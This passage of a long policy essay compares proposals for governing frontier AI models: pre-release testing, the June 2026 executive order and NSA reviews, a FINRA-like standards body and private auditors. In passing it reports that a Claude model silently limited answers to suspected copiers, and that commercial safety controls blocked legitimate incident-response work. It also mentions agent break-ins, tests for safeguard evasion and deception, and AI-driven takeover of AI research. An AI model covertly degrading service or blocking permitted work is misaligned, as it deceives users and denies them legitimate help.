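A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the Gemini break-ins, which happened during a test. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would apply earlier. Frontier developers would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new model or to use one internally. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Even a hostile commentary, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), reports that the government would have to follow a defined administrative process.

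A defined process matters more now than it did in June. A company can plan a release around a review because a release has a date. An official who can interrupt training or internal use can halt work that no customer has seen, and nobody outside the company may notice. Under American administrative law, a defined process would normally mean that officials give notice and reasons, hear the company's answer and defend their decision in court if the company sues. Without these steps, developers would have more to fear from the wider power than they did from the export controls.

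Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to build its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the period. An agency such as CAISSI would set capability thresholds, and no company could train or deploy a model beyond them unless its safety and security had improved to match. Diario TI notes that he gives no values for the thresholds. Federal law would set minimum requirements that states could exceed, and compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits.

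In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi agrees with Amodei about state law and liability but doubts that the tests and reports would constrain developers. The major developers already test their models, and he expects that a company that wanted to could write a risk report that satisfies the rules and reveals little. He observes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own safety policy alongside it. His warning about reports is fair, but a government examiner who runs the tests directly is harder to mislead with a report. The examiner still needs to know which result counts as a failure.

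Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise in steps, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

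OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that developers calculate it in different ways, which makes it hard to compare different companies' models. A regulator could not use the measure until someone had set a common text and method.

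OpenAI's statement puts the burden of proof on the developer but does not specify who would judge whether the developer has met it. Altman wrote that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become, but he did not say who would decide on its behalf. UA.News considers this the main difference between the companies. Amodei asks Congress for public agencies, licensed auditors and a power to forbid releases, whereas OpenAI specifies neither the government's role nor what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The two direct competitors agreed, in statements made on the same day, that a developer's confidence in its own model is not enough.

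### How far the comparison with medicines goes

Amodei wants an approval regime for AI but criticizes the one for drugs. In his June essay, he says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that candidates often don't work and often have serious safety problems. He fears that drugs discovered with the help of AI will overload the system. Wanting strict review of AI and faster review of these drugs is consistent if the risks differ as he believes. But an AI agency could become slow in the same way, and he does not explain what would prevent that.

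Some of the delay in medicine comes from waiting for patients' bodies to respond in clinical trials, whereas testers can run an AI model many times in a day. But a drug trial gives a firmer result, because the pill in the pharmacy contains the same molecule as the pill in the trial. A model may behave differently once a customer connects it to other software or trains it further, and someone may find a jailbreak that the testers missed.

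Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his work on the Food and Drug Administration, and Carson Ezell compared AI regulation with drug approval in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which the government licenses a product partly or wholly on the basis of experiments that meet a required minimum. They think simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI poorly. Regulators would struggle to define the product, and nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of the harms. The risks may also spread from one user to others, and several companies may share in building and deploying a single system. They do not rule approval out, since they expect better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to remove some of these obstacles.

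Their list implies that the authority would have to approve the whole system a company offers, including the tools connected to the model, and review it again after a major change. It would also need experiments whose results predict harm in ordinary use. Sexton accepts that clearance is an assessment, not a scientific fact, and therefore wants oversight to continue after release. This makes an approved model less like an approved drug than the slogan suggests, although drug regulators also withdraw products when later evidence is unfavorable.

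### China's approval system

China has run a form of approval for generative AI since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a service capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people must first carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees the process. The measures do not apply to models that a company develops or uses but does not offer to the public.

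The system has not stopped Chinese companies from launching products. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, first to invited users in March 2023, then to everyone on 31 August, about two weeks after the rules took effect. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. This total does not show how long each applicant waited or how many gave up, but it is evidence against the claim that prior approval must halt a fast-moving industry.

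The system's aims are less encouraging because, alongside more familiar rules on discrimination, privacy and intellectual property, the measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. American critics could reasonably cite these requirements as an example of how a state may use approval for political ends. American law protects speech far better, but a narrow statutory list of risks, like the one Amodei proposes, would still be worth having to guard against such use.

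The system also has not ensured that Chinese developers visibly test for catastrophic risks. In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its V3.2 model, which it described as competitive with the best American models but slightly behind them. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention in the accompanying documentation of safety testing before release. DeepSeek may have run such tests without publishing them. Transformer thought the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous.

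### Objections and replies

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that will protect it from competitors. According to UA.News, David Sacks accused the company in 2025 of spreading fear in pursuit of regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the rules that are supposed to restrain them. Hot Air claims that the outside auditors in Amodei's plan would come from a network of institutions that Anthropic, its investors and its associates control. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, suggests a different motive. Each new model costs far more than the last, so a slower race would make it easier for investors to see how developers could make a profit.

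The worry that review would protect established companies from competition is reasonable even if Anthropic is sincere. A review takes up a larger share of a small developer's budget than of a large one's, and a company that helped to write a standard will find it easier to meet. Critics gained another argument in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public. UA.News reports that one of the company's main lobbyists then promised changes on whether federal rules would override state law. Amodei endorsed a federal floor the following month.

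Supporters reply that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which already spend enormous sums on each model. Amodei leaves it to the regulator to draw that line, however, so start-ups and open-weight developers can't yet tell whether the rules would cover them. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues more broadly that real capture happens slowly and mostly out of public view, while the debate about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. His argument is persuasive about how Congress would pass a law, but less reassuring about the agency ten years later, when the public may have lost interest and the staff may deal with the same few companies every week. Testers employed by the government would at least not depend on the companies' fees, and this would answer much of Hot Air's complaint.

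A second objection is that cautious officials would cause delay. Sexton acknowledges this and cites a sunscreen ingredient that the Food and Drug Administration approved only in 2026, after years of use in Europe and Asia. His plan to give defenders of critical infrastructure early access would reduce the harm from delay for the users with the most urgent need, but scientists and businesses would still have to wait.

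A deadline would limit how long developers wait. But if they may release a model once the deadline passes, the review binds them only when CAISI has enough staff to finish in time, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns. Even a well-staffed agency might refuse approval on the last day to be safe. The law could make this harder by requiring written reasons for every refusal and an appeal quick enough to be useful in a market that changes within months, though this would not change whom the public blames.

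Open-weight and foreign models are a harder problem. Sexton's rule would cover any developer releasing a frontier model in the United States, but it could not prevent Americans or anyone else from downloading weights published abroad. At best, approval would therefore delay access to frontier capabilities, and the length of the delay would depend on the American lead. Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than six to 12 months over Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The two-month maximum in Gottheimer's bill would use up a third of a six-month lead or a sixth of a 12-month one. This loss does not have to grow with each model, because a developer can train the next one while it waits for a decision.

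Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would keep a company from using its newest model to build the next one, so the lost time could add up from one generation to the next while foreign developers carried on. He wants to slow those developers down as well, and supports three bills that would tighten restrictions on exports of AI chips and related technology. The Business Times reported on 30 November that legislators were still negotiating whether to include the bills in a defence bill that must pass by the end of the year.

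## The case for control by the security agencies

A civilian examiner of the kind Sexton and Amodei propose would ask whether a model is safe enough to release. American security officials also want to know what an adversary could do with it, whether defenders have had time to prepare, and whether their own agencies can use it. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the US spy agencies, told CNBC on 30 September that "super intelligence is a national security issue". Officials who take that view might want to hold back a model even if it works exactly as its developer intended.

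### Why officials want more than a safety check

Adversaries can use a released model much as anyone else can. Anthropic has said that the Iranian regime used the company's models to track and target US Navy ships in the Middle East, according to *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026). A competitor can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, so even paid access gives away some capability. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* reports that Anthropic apologised in June after users learned that Claude Fable 5 had been silently limiting its responses to people suspected of trying to copy it.

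But holding back a release does not stop theft. In October, authorities arrested an OpenAI software engineer whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in an office used for confidential meetings. Clayton said the case showed how far people would go to keep up with the United States or overtake it. If the allegation is true, the remedy is better security inside the company, which unreleased models need as much as released ones.

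Officials also want defenders to have the model first. After Claude Mythos Preview appeared, Homeland Security News Wire says, the White House believed that companies and agencies could use such models to repair as much software as possible before adversaries had anything similar. David Sacks said in May that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* reports early results from restricted access: Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 security flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and the model flagged more than 10,000 serious and previously unknown flaws across about 50 partner organisations. The second figure is weak evidence of how many systems became safer, because flagged flaws still have to be fixed.

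Early access to a model helps only the defenders who receive it. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, describes how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July. Its staff had to show an AI model the attackers' commands and code, but safety controls on the commercial services they tried blocked the work, so they used a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Ondrejka acknowledges that his company sells AI software to military commands and would benefit from looser access rules. The developers' own safeguards caused this problem, but a government list of approved users could cause the same one if it left out a company that suddenly needed help.

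A third worry is that a private company could withhold its technology from the state. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use has made this more than hypothetical. A June directive told defence and intelligence agencies to use several suppliers to avoid depending too heavily on any one, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. The directive concerns purchasing, so it is an inference that the same worry makes officials want control over releases. The power to delay a release would give officials something to bargain with, though it would not give the government a copy of the model.

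### The argument from decisive technology

The most ambitious argument is that the United States might never regain a lost lead. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Clayton told the Wall Street Journal in October, "The risk of not being first is high." He said coming second would increase both known and unknown risks, particularly from adversaries.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out a fuller version of this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares data for training models. They start from the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research. If each generation of systems builds a better one faster than human researchers could, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody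 could close it, whereas a country that falls behind in building ships can build more of them later. The state leading in AI might then develop weapons that its rivals could not counter, or find a way to disable their nuclear deterrent.

A security official could conclude that no company should be free to give such a lead away. But the three writers do not recommend a race for permanent dominance, because they expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems about to achieve it, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and warn that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke such attacks. They want governments to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and hostile states, as they do with the materials for nuclear weapons. Their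 argument supports state involvement in protecting weights more clearly than it supports Clayton's aim of being first.

This argument also fits release control rather badly. The decisive step, if it comes, would happen inside a company that used an unreleased model to build the next one. A review just before release would come too late to govern that step, while Amodei's proposed rules on internal use would at least apply at the right time. Nobody yet knows whether automated research would produce a lead that rivals could never close. The argument is stronger for downloadable weights, because publishing them gives every rival the model.

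### Two precedents for secrecy

American law already lets officials restrict knowledge that private people produce. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category called "Restricted Data". Unless the government has declassified it, information falls into this category if it concerns the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, or the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the restriction applies as soon as someone works it out, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a government file.

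The government tested this power in 1979, when it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the rule was compatible with freedom of speech.

The procedure under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is a closer precedent. The patent office lets defence agencies inspect applications that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order normally lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation, but may go to prison for deliberately disclosing the invention. In 1978, at the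 NSA's request, the office issued such an order to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, for an encryption device. The government withdrew the order after a public protest.

The first law covers nuclear information and the second covers patent applications, so neither gives officials general control over frontier models, whose weights developers usually protect as trade secrets. Still, Congress has been willing in both laws to let security agencies restrict private work before it causes any harm. But frontier models have many more civilian uses than bomb designs, which have almost none, so secrecy would deprive the public of far more. The patent law also lets inventors appeal and claim compensation, while the June order gives developers neither right.

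### From "proven safe" to a 30-day look

The June order began as something closer to a safety test. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, compared the plan to drug approval. He also promised companies "a clear road map" (Federal News Network, *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*, 2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played down his remarks inside the administration (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026).

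The draft that leaked later that month asked developers to give the government access to covered frontier models for 90 days before launch. The NSA would run classified tests, and civilian agencies would help define which models needed them. Görgen cites a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department were fighting over who would control the evaluations. The spy agencies also had support outside the administration. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for them not to have early access to advanced models.

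Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it that day, saying it "could have been a blocker" to the American lead over China. The Post reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks had each spoken to him since the previous evening. But the draft was already voluntary and included the clause ruling out a licensing requirement. Görgen objects mainly to the choice of reviewer. Drug regulators take public comments on their rules and defend their decisions in court, while intelligence agencies keep most of their work secret.

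The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the 90 days to a maximum of 30. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that Sacks called the change "a game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying their releases. That argument does not settle whether a month is long enough to examine a model. Sacks also said that the order was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not for each new version of an existing model. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports that in early July Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, repeated that the administration would not require formal licensing.

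### Section 3 of the June order, clause by clause

Section 3(a), as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The process also sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), among others. These officials advise the director but have no vote. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to see its model's results.

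Section 3(b) describes a three-part voluntary framework. First, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The company can then find out before it sets a launch date, but the process depends on the company coming forward.

Second, the developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner. The access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Under the requirement on "use", a developer might negotiate a ban on using the model for spying or attacks during the review, but the order does not itself impose one. The order also does not require the reviewers to reach a verdict, give reasons or tell the developer what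 to change. Section 3 gives them no power to stop the release, even if they find something alarming.

Third, the developer and the government together select the partners who will have early access. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the order has no criteria for choosing between applicants. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical in which officials secretly give the Republican Party's national committee early access to a model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats'. No such case is known, and it would be hard to reconcile with the stated purpose, but outsiders are not allowed to see the list of partners and so cannot check it.

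Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory requirement for licensing, preclearance or permits. The president gave up less than this suggests. A commentary in Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a new statute or some existing legal authority, and the order cites no specific one. The clause also limits only section 3. Under section 5(a), agencies keep whatever powers other laws give them, so the order did not prevent the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic ten days later. Developers therefore could not treat 3(c) as a promise that officials would not block a release.

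Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce against the United States in court. Presidents routinely include this clause in executive orders, but it matters here because developers give the government sensitive information about their models. If the review runs past 30 days, or an agency ignores the confidentiality terms, the company cannot sue under the order and would need a separate contract or another law. The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting sensitive details of models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers, even though the policy is meant to keep capabilities away from adversaries.

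### The framework that nobody has published

The administration said in early August that it had finished the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the process. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

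Some details have come out through the press. In August the White House told leading developers that the testing programme would exclude models with publicly available weights, according to ExecutiveGov. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper software.

Excluding open-weight models is hard to reconcile with the security argument, since nobody can recall published weights. The administration may have judged that current open-weight models were not capable enough to matter, or it may not have wanted to burden American companies that compete with Chinese ones. Either reason would make sense as industrial policy. But if an open-weight model crossed the NSA's threshold, the most dangerous kind of release would go unreviewed.

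Semafor's Reed Albergotti doubts that the government is hiding a serious safety test. He infers that the real purpose is to give the government a head start on new capabilities for attacking and defending computer networks, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is not an official explanation, but it fits the order's emphasis on cyber capabilities. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests a compromise in which officials keep the detailed tests classified but publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review.

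Some critics say the programme is already a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this claim on 26 June, after officials had acted against Anthropic and OpenAI had limited its new model at the officials' request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, later reached the same conclusion. It accepts that the executive may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and allow companies to challenge restrictions in court. Both organisations are judging how officials used the order together with their other powers, and the order alone would not support their conclusion.

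### Clayton's task force

On 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force, which reports directly to Trump and Wiles. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. AFP notes that he has no background in the technology industry. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office.

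An intelligence chief chairs the task force, but its known instructions fall short of taking control of releases. It has 120 days, or until about the start of February 2027, to assess the risks and opportunities of AI, review existing laws and recommend how the government should respond. Under its charter, it is to deal with threats while avoiding overregulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Asianet Newsable. Clayton has rejected a pause in development and said that existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with harms from AI.

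The task force held its first meeting on 15 October. On 3 December it agreed the timetable for the September accord with the signatory companies. The intelligence chief has therefore spent part of his time so far helping to organise self-certification. This fits his view that falling behind is the greater danger. A government that wants to be first has reason to get strong models early, but also to avoid delaying the companies that build them.

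### A reviewer that wants to use the model

The NSA collects foreign intelligence, partly by breaking into computer systems, and protects sensitive government networks. A model that finds software flaws would help it do both. On 27 August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models". ExecutiveGov links his statement to the NSA's effort to acquire the best AI systems faster and to the White House testing programme. Kosiba did not say which companies were taking part in the testing (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

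An intelligence agency legitimately wants good tools, which gives it interests as a reviewer that a safety examiner would not have. Suppose the NSA finds that a model can break into a widely used operating system. The agency could help the software's maker repair the flaw, or it could keep quiet and use the flaw against foreign targets. If it kept quiet, it would gain from a delay in the model's release, because other people with the model might find the same flaw and fix it. The agency might also be lenient with a model it was eager to buy, or officials might hint that a review would go faster if the developer dropped its limits on military use. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who praised the NSA's role in testing, said in a statement quoted by CyberScoop that he would watch for attempts to pressure companies into changing their products or terms of service for partisan or legally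 questionable ends.

Defenders of the agencies can reply that their expertise and their conflict of interest come from the same work. People who break into systems for a living are well placed to judge whether a model can do it, and the NSA may know from secret sources what adversaries can already do. A civilian examiner without that knowledge might approve a model that gives a hostile state a capability it lacks. The government also has long experience of weighing attack against defence through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, its procedure for handling software flaws.

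Under the charter for this process, which the White House published in 2017, an agency that finds a previously unknown software flaw submits it for review. A board representing the intelligence agencies and several departments, including Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security, decides whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for government use. The NSA runs the board's secretariat. Members consider how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and how valuable it is for intelligence. They try to reach consensus and vote if they cannot.

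Both sides can find some evidence in the procedure's history. By most accounts, the NSA exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years, expecting to keep the advantage to itself, and warned the company only after someone had stolen the agency's tool. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to spread through computers whose owners had not installed the fix, including many in British hospitals.

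A more encouraging case came in December 2026, when the NSA, itself a codebreaking agency, urged organisations to move to stronger encryption. It announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some current methods, as Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports. But its message was muddled. One statement described "a significant threat", while another, issued with two other government bodies, said recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters' *US tech firms urge shift to advanced encryption 'as soon as possible'* could not reconcile the two. The case is also easier than the one that worries critics, because the companies already knew about the weaknesses, so the NSA could not have kept them secret.

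The comparison with software flaws therefore supports the agencies' case only if they accept similar limits. The charter for flaws is public and gives other departments a vote, whereas the framework for models is secret, and the June order lets the NSA's director set the threshold after merely consulting others. The order creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws, but it does not require the NSA to send the clearinghouse the flaws it finds while testing a developer's model. Requiring the NSA to do so, unless a board of several agencies approved an exception, would address the most concrete part of the conflict while leaving the testing with the people who are best at it.

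Congress has also dealt with this kind of conflict by dividing an agency. The Atomic Energy Commission, created by the 1946 act, developed nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics complained that the commission put promotion ahead of safety, and in 1974 Congress moved safety regulation to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A similar division for frontier models would let the NSA test them and advise on secret threats, while an authority that had no operational use for the models decided whether to restrict a release. That authority would still depend on the NSA for much of its evidence, so it would need some staff with the clearances and skill to question that evidence.

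## Proposals that put a third party between developer and state

A developer that certifies its own model wants to sell it, and a security agency that reviews the model may want to use it. Several proposals would therefore give the testing to a third party whose findings both sides might accept. Developers could hope that the tester would not punish them for a quarrel with the government, and officials could hope that it would not play down a danger to protect sales. The tester would need enough access and skill to find a model's faults, and an income that does not depend on the result. The proposals differ most over what happens after a bad result. Some would keep the model off the market, while others would still let the developer decide whether to release it.

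### Hassabis's standards body

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026 by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposes a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines their firms and disciplines those that break them. The firms pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Hassabis would put independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the new body's board. The industry would probably provide most of the money, because skilled staff and large-scale testing are expensive.

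The body would choose a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. A model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". This avoids a problem with California's SB 53, whose computing threshold does not cover a dangerous model if the developer trained it efficiently. But somebody has to run the benchmarks before anyone knows whether the rules apply, and a developer that wanted to avoid review would have a reason to make its model score just below the thresholds.

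At first, companies would volunteer their models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, attempts to bypass safeguards, and signs of deception. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with national security tests. Developers would advise on the early tests, but Hassabis wants the body to eventually write its own tests and keep them private, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Once the procedure had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the US market.

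The rule could cover foreign and open models, whereas the White House excluded models with publicly available weights from its testing programme. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger were serious enough. That might ease the antitrust problem that OpenAI raised with Congress, if the law explicitly gave the body this power.

Hassabis and Amodei disagree about whether the government alone should make the final decision, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei wants a federal agency that can block releases from the start. Hassabis would begin with a voluntary scheme, which makes sense while nobody knows how well the tests work, but he does not settle who decides when they work well enough to become compulsory. The companies that fund the body might keep delaying that step. He also leaves open what happens if the body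 misses its 30-day deadline and how a developer could contest a failing result.

Appeals could work as they do at FINRA, where a broker can challenge a penalty within FINRA, then at the SEC, and then in federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court held, in a case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities, that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private body with the power to shut a developer out of the American market would presumably face the same objection, so a government agency would have to review such a decision before it took effect. Developers might still prefer this to the June export controls, because the agency would be reviewing the private body's written reasons.

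The idea had powerful supporters in July. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop. The regulator would report to the SEC, and Wall Street and the AI industry would help set its standards. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's version. Hassabis told Axios he hoped to have the body working before the end of the year. In September, however, the White House settled on the accord, under which each company hires its own auditor and no common body judges the models.

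### OpenAI's compulsory test without a veto

Six weeks before Hassabis released his plan, OpenAI asked Congress, in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), to make CAISI the government's main institution for frontier safety. CAISI is part of the state, so its tests would not count as a third-party audit. But CAISI has no use for the models in espionage, and private assessors would work alongside it.

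Under OpenAI's framework, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the staff and skill to do it. The agency would examine what the model can do, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block the release. The developer would make that decision and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

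Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow the safety rules. Separately, organisations certified by CAISI would periodically examine matters that a test at release might miss, such as the security of the weights, the company's internal use of powerful models, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier models that have not undergone a recognised evaluation. A developer that avoided the test would then lose government customers.

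The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that a test can control release if the evaluator cannot withhold permission. It accepts that disclosure and later liability can work together for most risks, but not for catastrophes, which neither can undo. It suggests replacing automatic permission after a missed deadline with a fixed-length extension.

Disclosure may deter developers more than this criticism implies. A company that released a model a day after CAISI had publicly warned that it could help someone make a pathogen would have trouble with its customers and insurers, and perhaps later with a jury. But this depends on the public seeing the warning, and a developer or the government would be most likely to redact findings about weapons. OpenAI seems to have changed its position since June, because the capability thresholds in its statement of 30 November would be hard to enforce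 if no one could stop a developer from crossing them.

OpenAI would build the federal rules on laws like SB 53 and then override state laws that address the same risks. The Institute warns that companies might be free of the old duties before the new ones apply, because Congress can cancel state law on the day it passes a bill, while CAISI would need years to develop its methods and certify assessors.

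### Private regulators that compete for customers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a larger role for private testers in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of some harm, and license private regulators to achieve it. Every company in the industry would have to hire one of these regulators and obey its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licence of any that fell short. Private regulators could pay their engineers market salaries and change a method without waiting for legislators.

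This approach works best when the government can measure each regulator's results. If a regulator of self-driving cars is lax, its customers' cars will have more accidents, and officials can count them. Catastrophes caused by AI will hopefully be too rare to count, so a lax regulator and a strict one could have identical records until a catastrophe happened. The government would have to measure something else, such as how often its own experts could get past the safeguards of each regulator's customers. It would then need many of the skills it had hoped the regulators would supply.

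Two California bills from 2025 took up parts of the idea. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defence in lawsuits over harm caused by those models. This would give companies a reason to seek certification voluntarily, but it would also remove some of the victims' protection based on a certificate that may be wrong. AB 1405 would have created a public state register of AI auditors and a channel for reporting their misconduct. The register would help customers identify auditors but not judge the quality of their work.

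### Audits in Illinois and in Congress

California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, but Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits starting in 2028. That leaves auditors some time to hire and train people.

In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have led two attempts. They published the first, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft called for twice-yearly audits of the leading developers and a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained to Roll Call that the draft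 did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

On 23 July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Like SB 53, it covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, but it classifies them by AI spending as well as revenue. According to PolicyRisk, a company counts as "large" if over the previous 36 months it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A well-funded start-up with relatively little revenue could therefore be large under the federal bill but avoid SB 53's heaviest duties, which begin at $500 million in annual revenue.

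The bill would require very large developers to undergo continuing assessments by licensed "independent verification organizations", according to BillTrack50. These verifiers would judge whether a developer's safety framework adequately reduces catastrophic risk. They would have to do more than auditors under the September accord, who check only whether a company's controls work as the company intended. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, describes the aim as a competitive marketplace of verifiers, which is close to Hadfield and Clark's design. OpenAI endorsed the plan for third-party reviews in September, according to CBS News.

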